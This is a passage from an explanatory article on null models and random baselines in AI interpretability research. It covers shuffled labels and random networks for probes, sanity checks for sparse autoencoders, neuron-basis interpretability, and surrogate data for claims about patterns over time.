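The same formula works for shuffled labels. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies it to probes that diagnose dementia from electrical recordings of the brain. A probe that distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670, while shuffled labels gave 0.517 on average. Despite this seemingly large difference, $p$ was 0.099, the value the formula gives when nine of 100 shuffles do at least as well. According to the paper, passing this test shows only that a probe depends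 on the labels, not that a pretrained network is better than a random one.

### How the test changed three probing results

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three standard probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. The first is sentiment in film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences and the trained BERT. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. The advantage over random networks grew towards the later layers, so training may have contributed something that this experiment could not detect reliably.

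For part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was random guessing. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but most of it is already in the words' input vectors, and random layers pass it on.

The third task repeats part of a well-known study of "world models", in which a linear probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The researchers kept the learned input vectors of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates ($R^2 \approx 0.45$), and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end, by about 25 standard deviations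 of the random results ($Z \approx 25$).

A $Z$ of 25 does not imply a large effect, because $Z$ divides the difference in $R^2$ by its standard deviation across the random networks, which can be tiny. If that standard deviation were 0.004, a gain of 0.10 would give a $Z$ of 25. The experiment supports the claim that training the layers improved the linear map of places, but much of the map was already in the input vectors, before any layer had processed the name.

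Networks with random weights come much closer to matching trained networks on some tasks than on others. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses vision networks to predict activity in a brain region involved in object recognition. The mean correlation was 0.355 for trained networks and 0.162, nearly half as high, for untrained ones. In *Reason to Play* (2026), which predicts the brain activity of people playing video games, trained language models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as random ones. An earlier study of the same recordings had reported a significant difference between two other models but included no random networks.

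### What each randomisation preserves

Full randomisation destroys everything the network has learned, so it can't locate the source of a finding. Other null models keep more:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a difference from it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in place of activations | How common each label is | Every link to the input | The activations carry some information |
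| Random weights throughout | Architecture and input text | Everything the network learned | Training matters |
| Random weights in some blocks | Learned input vectors and the other blocks | What those blocks learned | Training those blocks matters |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles | Alignment with single units | Single units have a special role |
| A partly trained checkpoint | Early learning | What later training added | Later training matters |

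The test in the top row is the weakest. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) gives each token a vector of random numbers, trains a probe on these vectors and subtracts its score from the score of the probe trained on the model's activations. This removes what a probe can gain from the frequencies of the labels, but not what it can gain from information about the input that a network with random weights would also pass on.

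*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses two controls that are easy to confuse with random labels and random weights. One multiplies the activations by a random matrix that reduces them to 64 numbers, and the other replaces them with counts of short letter sequences in the text. A random projection keeps part of the original activation, so a probe can do well on it, and the paper rightly treats it as a test of compression rather than a chance baseline. The letter counts test what a probe can predict from the wording without any network.

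Randomising only some of a model's layers can be more informative than randomising all of them, especially when combined with a control task. Hewitt and Liang put untrained recurrent layers on top of ELMo's learned word vectors. A linear probe predicted 96.3% of part-of-speech tags correctly from this hybrid and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone, the trained layers seemed to add almost nothing. On random tags, however, the probe scored 75.7% with the hybrid and 65.2% with ELMo. The probe on ELMo was less able to rely on recognising words but predicted the real tags just as well, which suggests that training had added some information about grammar.

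Rotation needs the most care, because for many claims it cannot produce a different result. Let $Q$ be a random rotation and $w$ the direction that a linear probe uses. Then

$$w^\top h = (Qw)^\top (Qh)$$

so a probe on the rotated activations can make exactly the same predictions. Every null result equals the observed one, and the formula gives $p = (1+B)/(B+1) = 1$ whether or not the network learned anything. (Rescaling each dimension before fitting the probe can change this slightly.) Clusters and circles also survive a rotation.

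A random rotation of a layer tests whether its individual units are meaningful. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied 256 units in AlexNet, an image network trained to recognise places. They counted the visual concepts, such as lamps or people, that matched the image regions where at least one unit was most active. After they randomly rotated the layer, the count fell by 80%. The next layer could undo the rotation and leave every classification unchanged, so the rotation reduced only the alignment between concepts and units.

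The effect of rotating activations depends on where in the network they come from. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that a researcher can apply any invertible linear map to word vectors and its inverse to the next weights without changing the model's behaviour, so the axes of that space have no special status. Where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, training can favour features that align with units. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) tested this on image networks. Rotating activations at points without such a function did not reduce the number of interpretable units, and in one network the number increased.

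A partly trained checkpoint is the closest of these null models to the finished network, but it is the hardest to interpret because it may already contain the structure in question. If it gives the same result as the finished model, the structure may be an artefact, or training may have produced it early. A series of checkpoints that starts at random weights, like the 32 that He and colleagues tested, can help distinguish these cases.

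### Unfair or too few random networks

A random network isn't automatically a fair comparison, because trained and untrained networks can differ in ways unrelated to the claim being tested. Several studies have reported that untrained networks match activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, at least as well as trained networks do. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces one such result to a choice in the analysis. Some networks rescale their activations using averages collected during training, and the untrained network had not collected suitable ones. Under one way of preparing the data, the comparison mostly reflected how strongly each image activated the network overall, especially for the untrained network. With a method fixed in advance, the trained network matched V1 activity better in two sets of brain recordings.

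The number of random networks also matters more than the number of inputs. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares how closely the activations of small language models trained on children's stories or computer code match recordings of the human brain. On one benchmark, story models scored 0.053 higher than code models, a highly significant difference. They scored 0.057 higher than random networks, but this difference was not significant ($p = 0.145$ after correction for twelve tests) because the random networks varied more and, judging by the statistics, there were very few of them. The 95% interval for the difference from random networks, 0.022 to 0.092 before correction, is compatible with a large benefit from training. A study that treated a single random network as a fixed baseline would have missed this uncertainty.

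### Why beating a random network does not show use

The test statistic depends only on activations and labels, not on the network's output, so no value of $p$, however small, can show that the network relies on the structure.

Li and colleagues' results illustrate the difference between how well a probe can decode a property and how much the model uses it. For each of five linguistic properties, they found the attention heads in GPT-2 that their method needed, removed them and measured how much the model's loss at predicting text rose. The loss was 3.42 with every head in place and 6.94 after they removed the same number of heads at random. Parts of speech had the highest probing accuracy of the five properties, but removing their heads raised the loss to 7.21, compared with 7.64 for named entities, such as people and companies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of this damage may come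 from losing other things that the same heads do, so the figures are a rough guide to each property's importance.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that researchers tend to lump together as fragility:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or comes from many uncorrected tests.
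- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can decode a concept and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT combines the first and the last. Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks deal with much of the mismatch. The paper considers non-identifiability the deeper problem and gives a small example. A network has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two internal nodes that both copy it, $A = X$ and $B = X$, and an output that is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher looks for the part responsible for the output by setting all other nodes to 0. Node $A$ alone reproduces the output, and so does node $B$. Choosing the smallest explanation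 doesn't help, because the two are the same size.

A comparison with random networks would not help either, since both explanations could pass it. The researcher needs a further experiment to show that both nodes matter. Setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that includes only $B$. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation with only $A$ in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

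*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many improvements to interpretability methods so far, including probes of limited capacity and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is its reply to the possible objection that the faults described above belong to particular methods and call for better methods rather than more statistics. Hewitt and Liang's work supports the reply, because they needed random labels to discover that probes with 10 hidden units were better than probes with 1,000. The dispute over prompting also supports it, because prompting is the best or the worst of three methods depending on what researchers randomise.

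The objection is partly right, though. A $p$-value can't fix an explanation of the wrong kind or distinguish between two that fit equally well, and the paper itself proposes a better experiment as the remedy for the two-node network. But the extra computation is a weak reason to leave the statistics out, because none of these tests requires retraining the network, and researchers can reuse saved activations for shuffled labels or rotations.

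## Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for structure in activations without labels, whereas a probe can only find a property for which they have labels. An SAE is a small network that represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers read the texts on which a direction is most active and then name it, for example "legal terminology". Because there are no labels to shuffle, they need other null models, and have tried randomising the language model, randomising parts of the SAE, and building artificial activations from features they chose themselves.

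An SAE has one hidden layer. It computes

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. Researchers call the entries of $z$ latents. The function $f$ sets most of them to zero, and each active latent adds its own direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, to the reconstruction. The standard version minimises

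$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalises the sum of the latents' activations, which pushes the SAE to use few latents. Newer designs control the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for the 2,304-dimensional activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

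All these designs assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. The loss is calculated separately for each token and then summed, so it has no term that connects different positions in a text. Training finds the best description of this kind whether or not the network computes with such directions.

In an extreme case, an SAE can find readable features before the network has computed anything. At the input of a language model, the activation depends only on the current token, so there are only as many different activations as tokens in the vocabulary. An SAE with at least that many latents can give each token its own latent and reconstruct every activation with just one active, which is the sparsest possible code. Each latent would also be easy to name ("the word *papers*"). The same would happen if the tokens' vectors were random, as long as each token always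 had the same vector.

### Readable features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how far this goes in complete models. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

| Version | Token vectors | Other weights |
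|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised except token vectors | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained vectors | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | Random, as at the start of training | Random, as at the start of training |
| Control | New random vector at every occurrence | Learned |

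The control removes the link between a word and its vector, so a latent can't learn to detect a particular word.

To score readability, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, read the texts on which a latent was most active and wrote a description of the latent. The model then received texts with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is an AUROC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

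For Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific in larger dictionaries. Each dictionary had 64 latents per dimension, which gives 32,768 for Pythia-70m, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9b, about five times the vocabulary size. But dictionary size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because results for Pythia-160m changed little between 12,288 and 98,304 latents.

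Random models' scores on the standard measures of reconstruction were also closer to the trained model's scores than to the control's. One common measure is how much worse the language model predicts text when its activations are replaced with the reconstructed ones. It can't be used for this comparison because a random model predicts text badly with any activations.

The readability score also missed differences between good and bad SAEs. On Pythia-1b, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. It reconstructed activations much less well than the standard SAE, but its latents were about as readable.

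### Why random layers keep these features

A random network can preserve sparse structure that was already in its input. If an activation is a sparse sum, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\,\text{noise}$$

The same few entries of $z$ are active as before, and only the directions have changed. A transformer's running sum also starts with the token's own vector, which helps preserve the token's identity through many random layers.

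Random layers may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues built artificial activations from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed them through a small MLP with random weights. Before the MLP, SAEs could describe these activations much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. After the MLP, the difference was small, and SAEs could describe the outputs fairly sparsely even when the input was noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparse structure or creating it matters more in a random transformer. The control suggests that sparse structure made from noise is not enough to produce readable latents, since the control's latents scored near chance. However, the control used trained layers, so it does not test random ones directly.

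Random networks may compare less well on other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. In language, many concepts have their own rare words, but a knight fork, a position in which one knight attacks two pieces, has no token of its own, so an SAE can't find it by detecting a token.

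### Measuring abstractness

If the latents in random models mostly detect single words, a measure of how many different words activate a latent should separate them from the latents in trained models. Heap and colleagues took the texts on which a latent was most active, computed the share $p_v$ of its total activation that fell on each token $v$, and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

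A latent active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8 \approx 2.1$.

Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in the random versions it was generally lower and did not rise. One latent from layer 28 of a partly random Pythia-6.9b was active on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". A latent from layer 20 of the fully random version was active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and the language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In layer 8 of the trained model, one latent was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

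High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, because the control's latents also had high entropy, yet they were active on many unrelated words and had poor descriptions. In the random versions, latents that were active on more tokens tended to have worse descriptions, whereas the trained Pythia-6.9b had a group of latents with both high entropy and high readability. Averaging over all latents obscures this group, which is why the overall readability scores looked alike.

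This evidence comes from one model family, and a single model wrote the descriptions. Entropy over tokens is also a crude measure. A latent that detects one word only in a particular sense would score 0, even though recognising that sense requires context. A more direct test would match each latent in the trained model with the latent in the random model that activates on the most similar set of tokens. Trained-model latents without a good match would be the best candidates for something the network had learned.

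### Artificial activations with known features

Randomising the language model shows that readable latents don't require training. It can't show whether an SAE finds the right features when they exist, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and formed each activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and set the number of active latents to 20. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was more than 0.8.

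In one version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (nested-dictionary) SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered only 3. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find other solutions.

In a more realistic version of the experiment, a few features were common and most were rare. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect how many features an SAE had found. Nearly all the recovered features were common, because the most common 8% account for slightly more than half of the variance and an SAE loses little by missing most of the rest.

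The features in this test were independent of one another, unlike those in language. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. But the test may be harder than the real problem in another way, because its active features are more crowded and so interfere more. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one active latent for every fourteen in their SAEs for Gemma. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the overlap between a random inactive direction and the activation has a standard deviation of about 0.45 times the strength of one feature. With 160 active in 2,304 dimensions, it is about 0.26 times. Nobody knows how many features are really active in a language model, so this comparison depends on the number of active latents set for the SAE.

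Korznikov and colleagues also tried an existing benchmark whose artificial features are correlated. They tested each design with 20 and with 100 active latents, and measured recovery as the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. TopK again did best, scoring 0.825 with 100 active latents. Matryoshka scored only 0.375 at that setting despite explaining 84% of the variance, so a high explained variance did not guarantee that an SAE had found the features. On this benchmark it was still a good guide to which of two SAEs had found more, since ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery, with one adjacent pair swapped.

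The preference for common features also appears in a more favourable account of SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) assumes that language models contain elementary features and derives that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep many of the features found by smaller ones, and SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Both predictions held for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. This is evidence against the view that SAE features are mostly accidents of one training run. It does not show where the features come from, because common words would also give stable latents in a random network. Repeating the comparison on random weights would show how much of the stability depends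 on training.

### Randomising half of the autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three restricted versions alongside an ordinary one:

- The frozen decoder keeps the random directions it starts with, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
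- The soft-frozen decoder can learn new directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They compared these baselines with the full SAE on three tasks besides reconstruction. For interpretability, a language model wrote descriptions of 200 latents and used them to predict which texts would activate each latent. In sparse probing, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from the one latent that best separated examples with the concept from those without it. Causal editing tested whether changing latents could change one fact without changing others. For example, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still state that people there speak French.

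The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match full SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These scores come from different baselines. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
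|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the full SAE on every evaluation. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one latent but falls far behind on causal editing, while the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder.

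Each baseline also randomises only one half of the SAE, and the other half may be the one that matters for the task. Probing and interpretability both depend on which texts activate a latent, which the encoder determines. Freezing only the decoder is a weak test for these two tasks because the encoder can still learn. Freezing the encoder is a stronger test, and that baseline scored 0.083 below the full SAE on probing with one latent and 0.118 below with five. On interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5, only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the full SAE averaged 0.90.

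Even so, 0.638 is well above the 0.5 that guessing would give on probing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of random latents will correlate with almost any concept, and probing uses only the best one. The salmon analysis selected voxels in a similar way. A fair chance level for sparse probing is therefore the score of the best latent in an equally large random dictionary, which the frozen encoder provides.

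The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, and infer that the SAE performs well without learning meaningful directions. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature that closely. A direction $w$ can satisfy the restriction and still point partly towards any feature $f$ at right angles to its random start $r$:

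$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with typically about 0.02 between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The next table adds the similarity that each limit allows, with the completely frozen decoder at the bottom. The decoders in this table all started from uniformly random directions. The frozen decoder in the previous table has different scores because it started from directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations.

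| Required similarity to the random start | Possible similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | about 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The causal editing score stays near 0.7 when the decoder directions can rotate slightly, and drops to 0.562 when they are fixed. So the task depends on learned directions, but a small amount of learning is enough. The score for probing with one latent hardly depends on how far the decoder directions can rotate, as expected, because probing uses only the encoder's output.

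Causal editing was much less informative at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, because the full SAEs barely edited anything there and the baselines had almost nothing to match. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The full SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. Probing showed a larger gap at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B than at layer 12. With one latent, the best baseline scored 5 to 8 points below the full SAE at layer 19.

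Across all layers and both models, the full SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and causal editing. The other 19 don't show that the two perform equally, because each comparison used only three training runs. The soft-frozen decoder was never significantly worse than the full SAE on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines with every new design and interpreting the gap separately for each task. Their results support this advice more strongly than the claim that random baselines match trained SAEs.

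### The assumption that tokens are independent

The random baselines test whether an SAE's scores require learning. *Priors in Time* tests one of the assumptions in the loss. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read the loss as a statistical model in which the reconstruction error measures the fit to the data and the sparsity penalty $\mathcal{R}$ acts as a prior. Since the penalty is a sum over positions, the prior is a product:

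$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda \mathcal{R}(z_t)}$$

A prior that is a product over positions assumes that the latents at each position are independent of those at every other position. It also assumes that, on average, about as many latents are active at the start of a text as at the end.

Lubana and colleagues compared these expectations with activations from two language models. The activations' intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent quantities they vary along, rose steadily with position in the text. Correlations between activations at different positions also depended on where in the text those positions were. Neither pattern appeared in surrogate data that the researchers constructed to have the same statistical properties at every position. The 500 preceding activations together accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the next one. For comparison,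 500 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would account for 22% of the variance of a random vector.

Dependence between tokens contradicts the SAE's prior, but a wrong prior doesn't necessarily distort the result. If neighbouring tokens have similar activations, an SAE can give them similar latents even though the loss doesn't reward this. Lubana and colleagues argue that the limit on active latents prevents it. When activations vary along more dimensions than the limit allows, the SAE has to divide them into regions with different sets of active latents, so two similar activations can get different codes.

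They propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each code into two parts that share a dictionary $D$:

$$\hat{x}_t = D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

An attention module computes the predictable part $z_{p,t}$ as a weighted average over the codes of earlier tokens. The novel part $z_{n,t}$ is an ordinary sparse code for the remainder, and the sparsity penalty applies only to this part. On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73% of the variance in stories, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and the two performed equally well on web text and computer code. Reconstruction quality therefore does not favor either assumption.

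The codes themselves differ much more. Lubana and colleagues split activations into a part that changes slowly over a text and a part that changes fast, then used CKA to compare each part with the codes:

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Temporal method, novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Temporal method, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

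When the researchers clustered the tokens of a story by their codes, standard SAEs grouped occurrences of the same word, such as "and". The predictable part grouped neighbouring tokens into stretches that seemed to match the events of the story. In 50 artificial stories with marked events, its codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable codes linked the words according to the correct reading, while the SAE codes followed the misleading one.

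The new method replaces one assumption with others. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that it now treats the novel part as independent over time, which may also be wrong. It also assumes that the predictable part is an average over the past, which affects these results more directly because averages change slowly whatever is being averaged. If the codes were pure noise and the method took a plain average of the last 20, neighbouring averages would share 19 of their 20 terms and have a correlation of 0.95. Averages ten tokens apart would still have a correlation of 0.5. Tokens in the same event are usually closer together than tokens in different events, so averaged noise would also look more similar within events.

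The learned attention weights could still follow real events, and a plain average would not explain why a boundary falls where it does. To show that they do, researchers could compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within one event and some separated by a boundary. Running the method on a random network would also help.

CEBRA, the contrastive encoder that Harrasse and colleagues used for reasoning traces, is similarly biased toward smoothness. An analyst using CEBRA or the temporal method is likely to find lasting states, while one using a standard SAE is likely to find features that turn on and off with single words. Both descriptions may fit the same activations equally well.

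### The network's own neurons

A fitted dictionary always raises the question of what the fitting contributed. The neurons of a network's MLPs, the hidden units of those modules, avoid this problem. Each neuron $j$ has an activation $a_j$ and one fixed output vector $w_j$, and the module adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j(h)\, w_j$$

to the running sum. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact and requires no further training. It covers only what the MLPs add, whereas an SAE on the running sum also describes the output of the attention modules.

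Researchers moved from neurons to SAEs mainly because many neurons are active on several unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence for this. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, seemed interpretable. According to Cammarata, ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without changing the network's size or training data.

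In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the Gospel writer John. Judged by its inputs, it seems to mix two unrelated topics, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because a neuron can do different things in different texts without doing them at the same time.

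*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, so the fitted dictionary offered no advantage in sparsity over the network's existing units. The paper also used neurons to trace how a model arrives at an output.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured sparsity differently. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its MLP units for each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of those units' activations, and the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This score has the same weakness that Heap and colleagues found in SAE scores, because a neuron that responds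 to a single word is easy to describe. A stronger test replaced a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, so the descriptions capture much of what the network uses the neurons for.

The sparsity result may not hold for other kinds of model. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, which uses all its neurons for every token, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, compared with 7.8% in the experiment by Tigges and colleagues. But because the largest model has many more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation that lists every important neuron for a token therefore gets longer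 as models grow.

Neurons are also more useful for some tasks than others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that adding selected neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

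## Shuffled order and surrogate data for patterns over time

Random labels and random weights test what a single activation contains, but claims about lasting states, cycles and stages concern the order of activations and need other null models. Almost anything that changes slowly can appear to have these patterns, and a language model's activations often change slowly because much of the context carries over from one sentence to the next. If an analyst divides the activation space into regions, a slow sequence will stay in each region for a while, as if it had states. Over a short stretch, it may rise and fall once or twice, like a cycle. If it drifts in one direction, a clustering program will divide it into early, middle and late parts that are easy to mistake for stages.

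### A series with no states

A first-order autoregressive series is about the simplest thing that changes slowly:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Each value in the series is 0.9 times the previous value plus independent Gaussian noise. With a noise variance of 0.19, the series is stationary (its statistics are the same at every step) and has a variance of 1. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9. The same rule generates every value, so there are no hidden states to find.

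Suppose an analyst nevertheless calls everything above zero state A and everything below zero state B. To find how long these "states" last, write the next value as $x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $e$ is independent noise with variance 1. The pair $(x_t, e)$ is a point in a plane, and it is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The sign of $x_t$ changes across one line through the origin and the sign of $x_{t+1}$ across another, and the two lines meet at the angle $\arccos\rho$. The signs differ only if the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, so

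$$P(\text{same sign}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

For $\rho = 0.9$ this probability is about 0.86, and the average run lasts seven steps. Shuffling the series brings the correlation to zero, the probability to 0.5 and the average run to two steps. The series therefore passes a shuffle test easily. This result shows that order matters in the series, but it does not justify concluding that the series has states.

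Comparing two models doesn't rule out smoothness as the explanation, because a reasoning model whose activations merely changed more smoothly than its base model's would also show longer runs. In an autoregressive series split at zero, raising the correlation between successive steps from 0.80 to 0.95 raises persistence from 0.80 to 0.90, which doubles the average run from about five steps to ten. In the persistent-state study by Harrasse and colleagues, reasoning models' runs were 1.9 to 3.2 times as long in the true order as after shuffling. The autoregressive series produces the same ratios with correlations between 0.68 and 0.88, although the comparison is rough because the study's regimes were not a two-way split.

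A closer look at the series would raise doubts about whether A and B are separate regimes. Its values form a single hump, and the cut between A and B falls where they are most common. The switches also cluster at the cut. From a value of 0.1, the series has a 42% chance of falling below zero at the next step, but from a value of 2 the chance is less than one in 50,000. In a standard switching model, the chance of leaving a regime depends only on the current regime.

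A switching dynamical system would probably work for this series, because one linear rule is enough to describe it. A criterion that penalises extra regimes should therefore select a single regime. Motion that is smooth but curved is still a problem. In the Lorenz system, for example, researchers' fits kept improving up to about 200 regimes.

### What each null model keeps

Surrogate data are artificial data that share chosen simple properties with the real data and are otherwise random. Surrogates that share more properties are a stricter test, and more alternative explanations are ruled out when a finding is stronger in the real data than in the surrogates.

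| Null model | What it keeps | What a difference from it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled steps | The set of values | Order matters |
| Fitted autoregressive series | Also the link between neighbouring steps | One linear rule with Gaussian noise is not enough |
| Phase-randomised series | The correlation at every time lag | No stationary linear process with Gaussian noise is enough |
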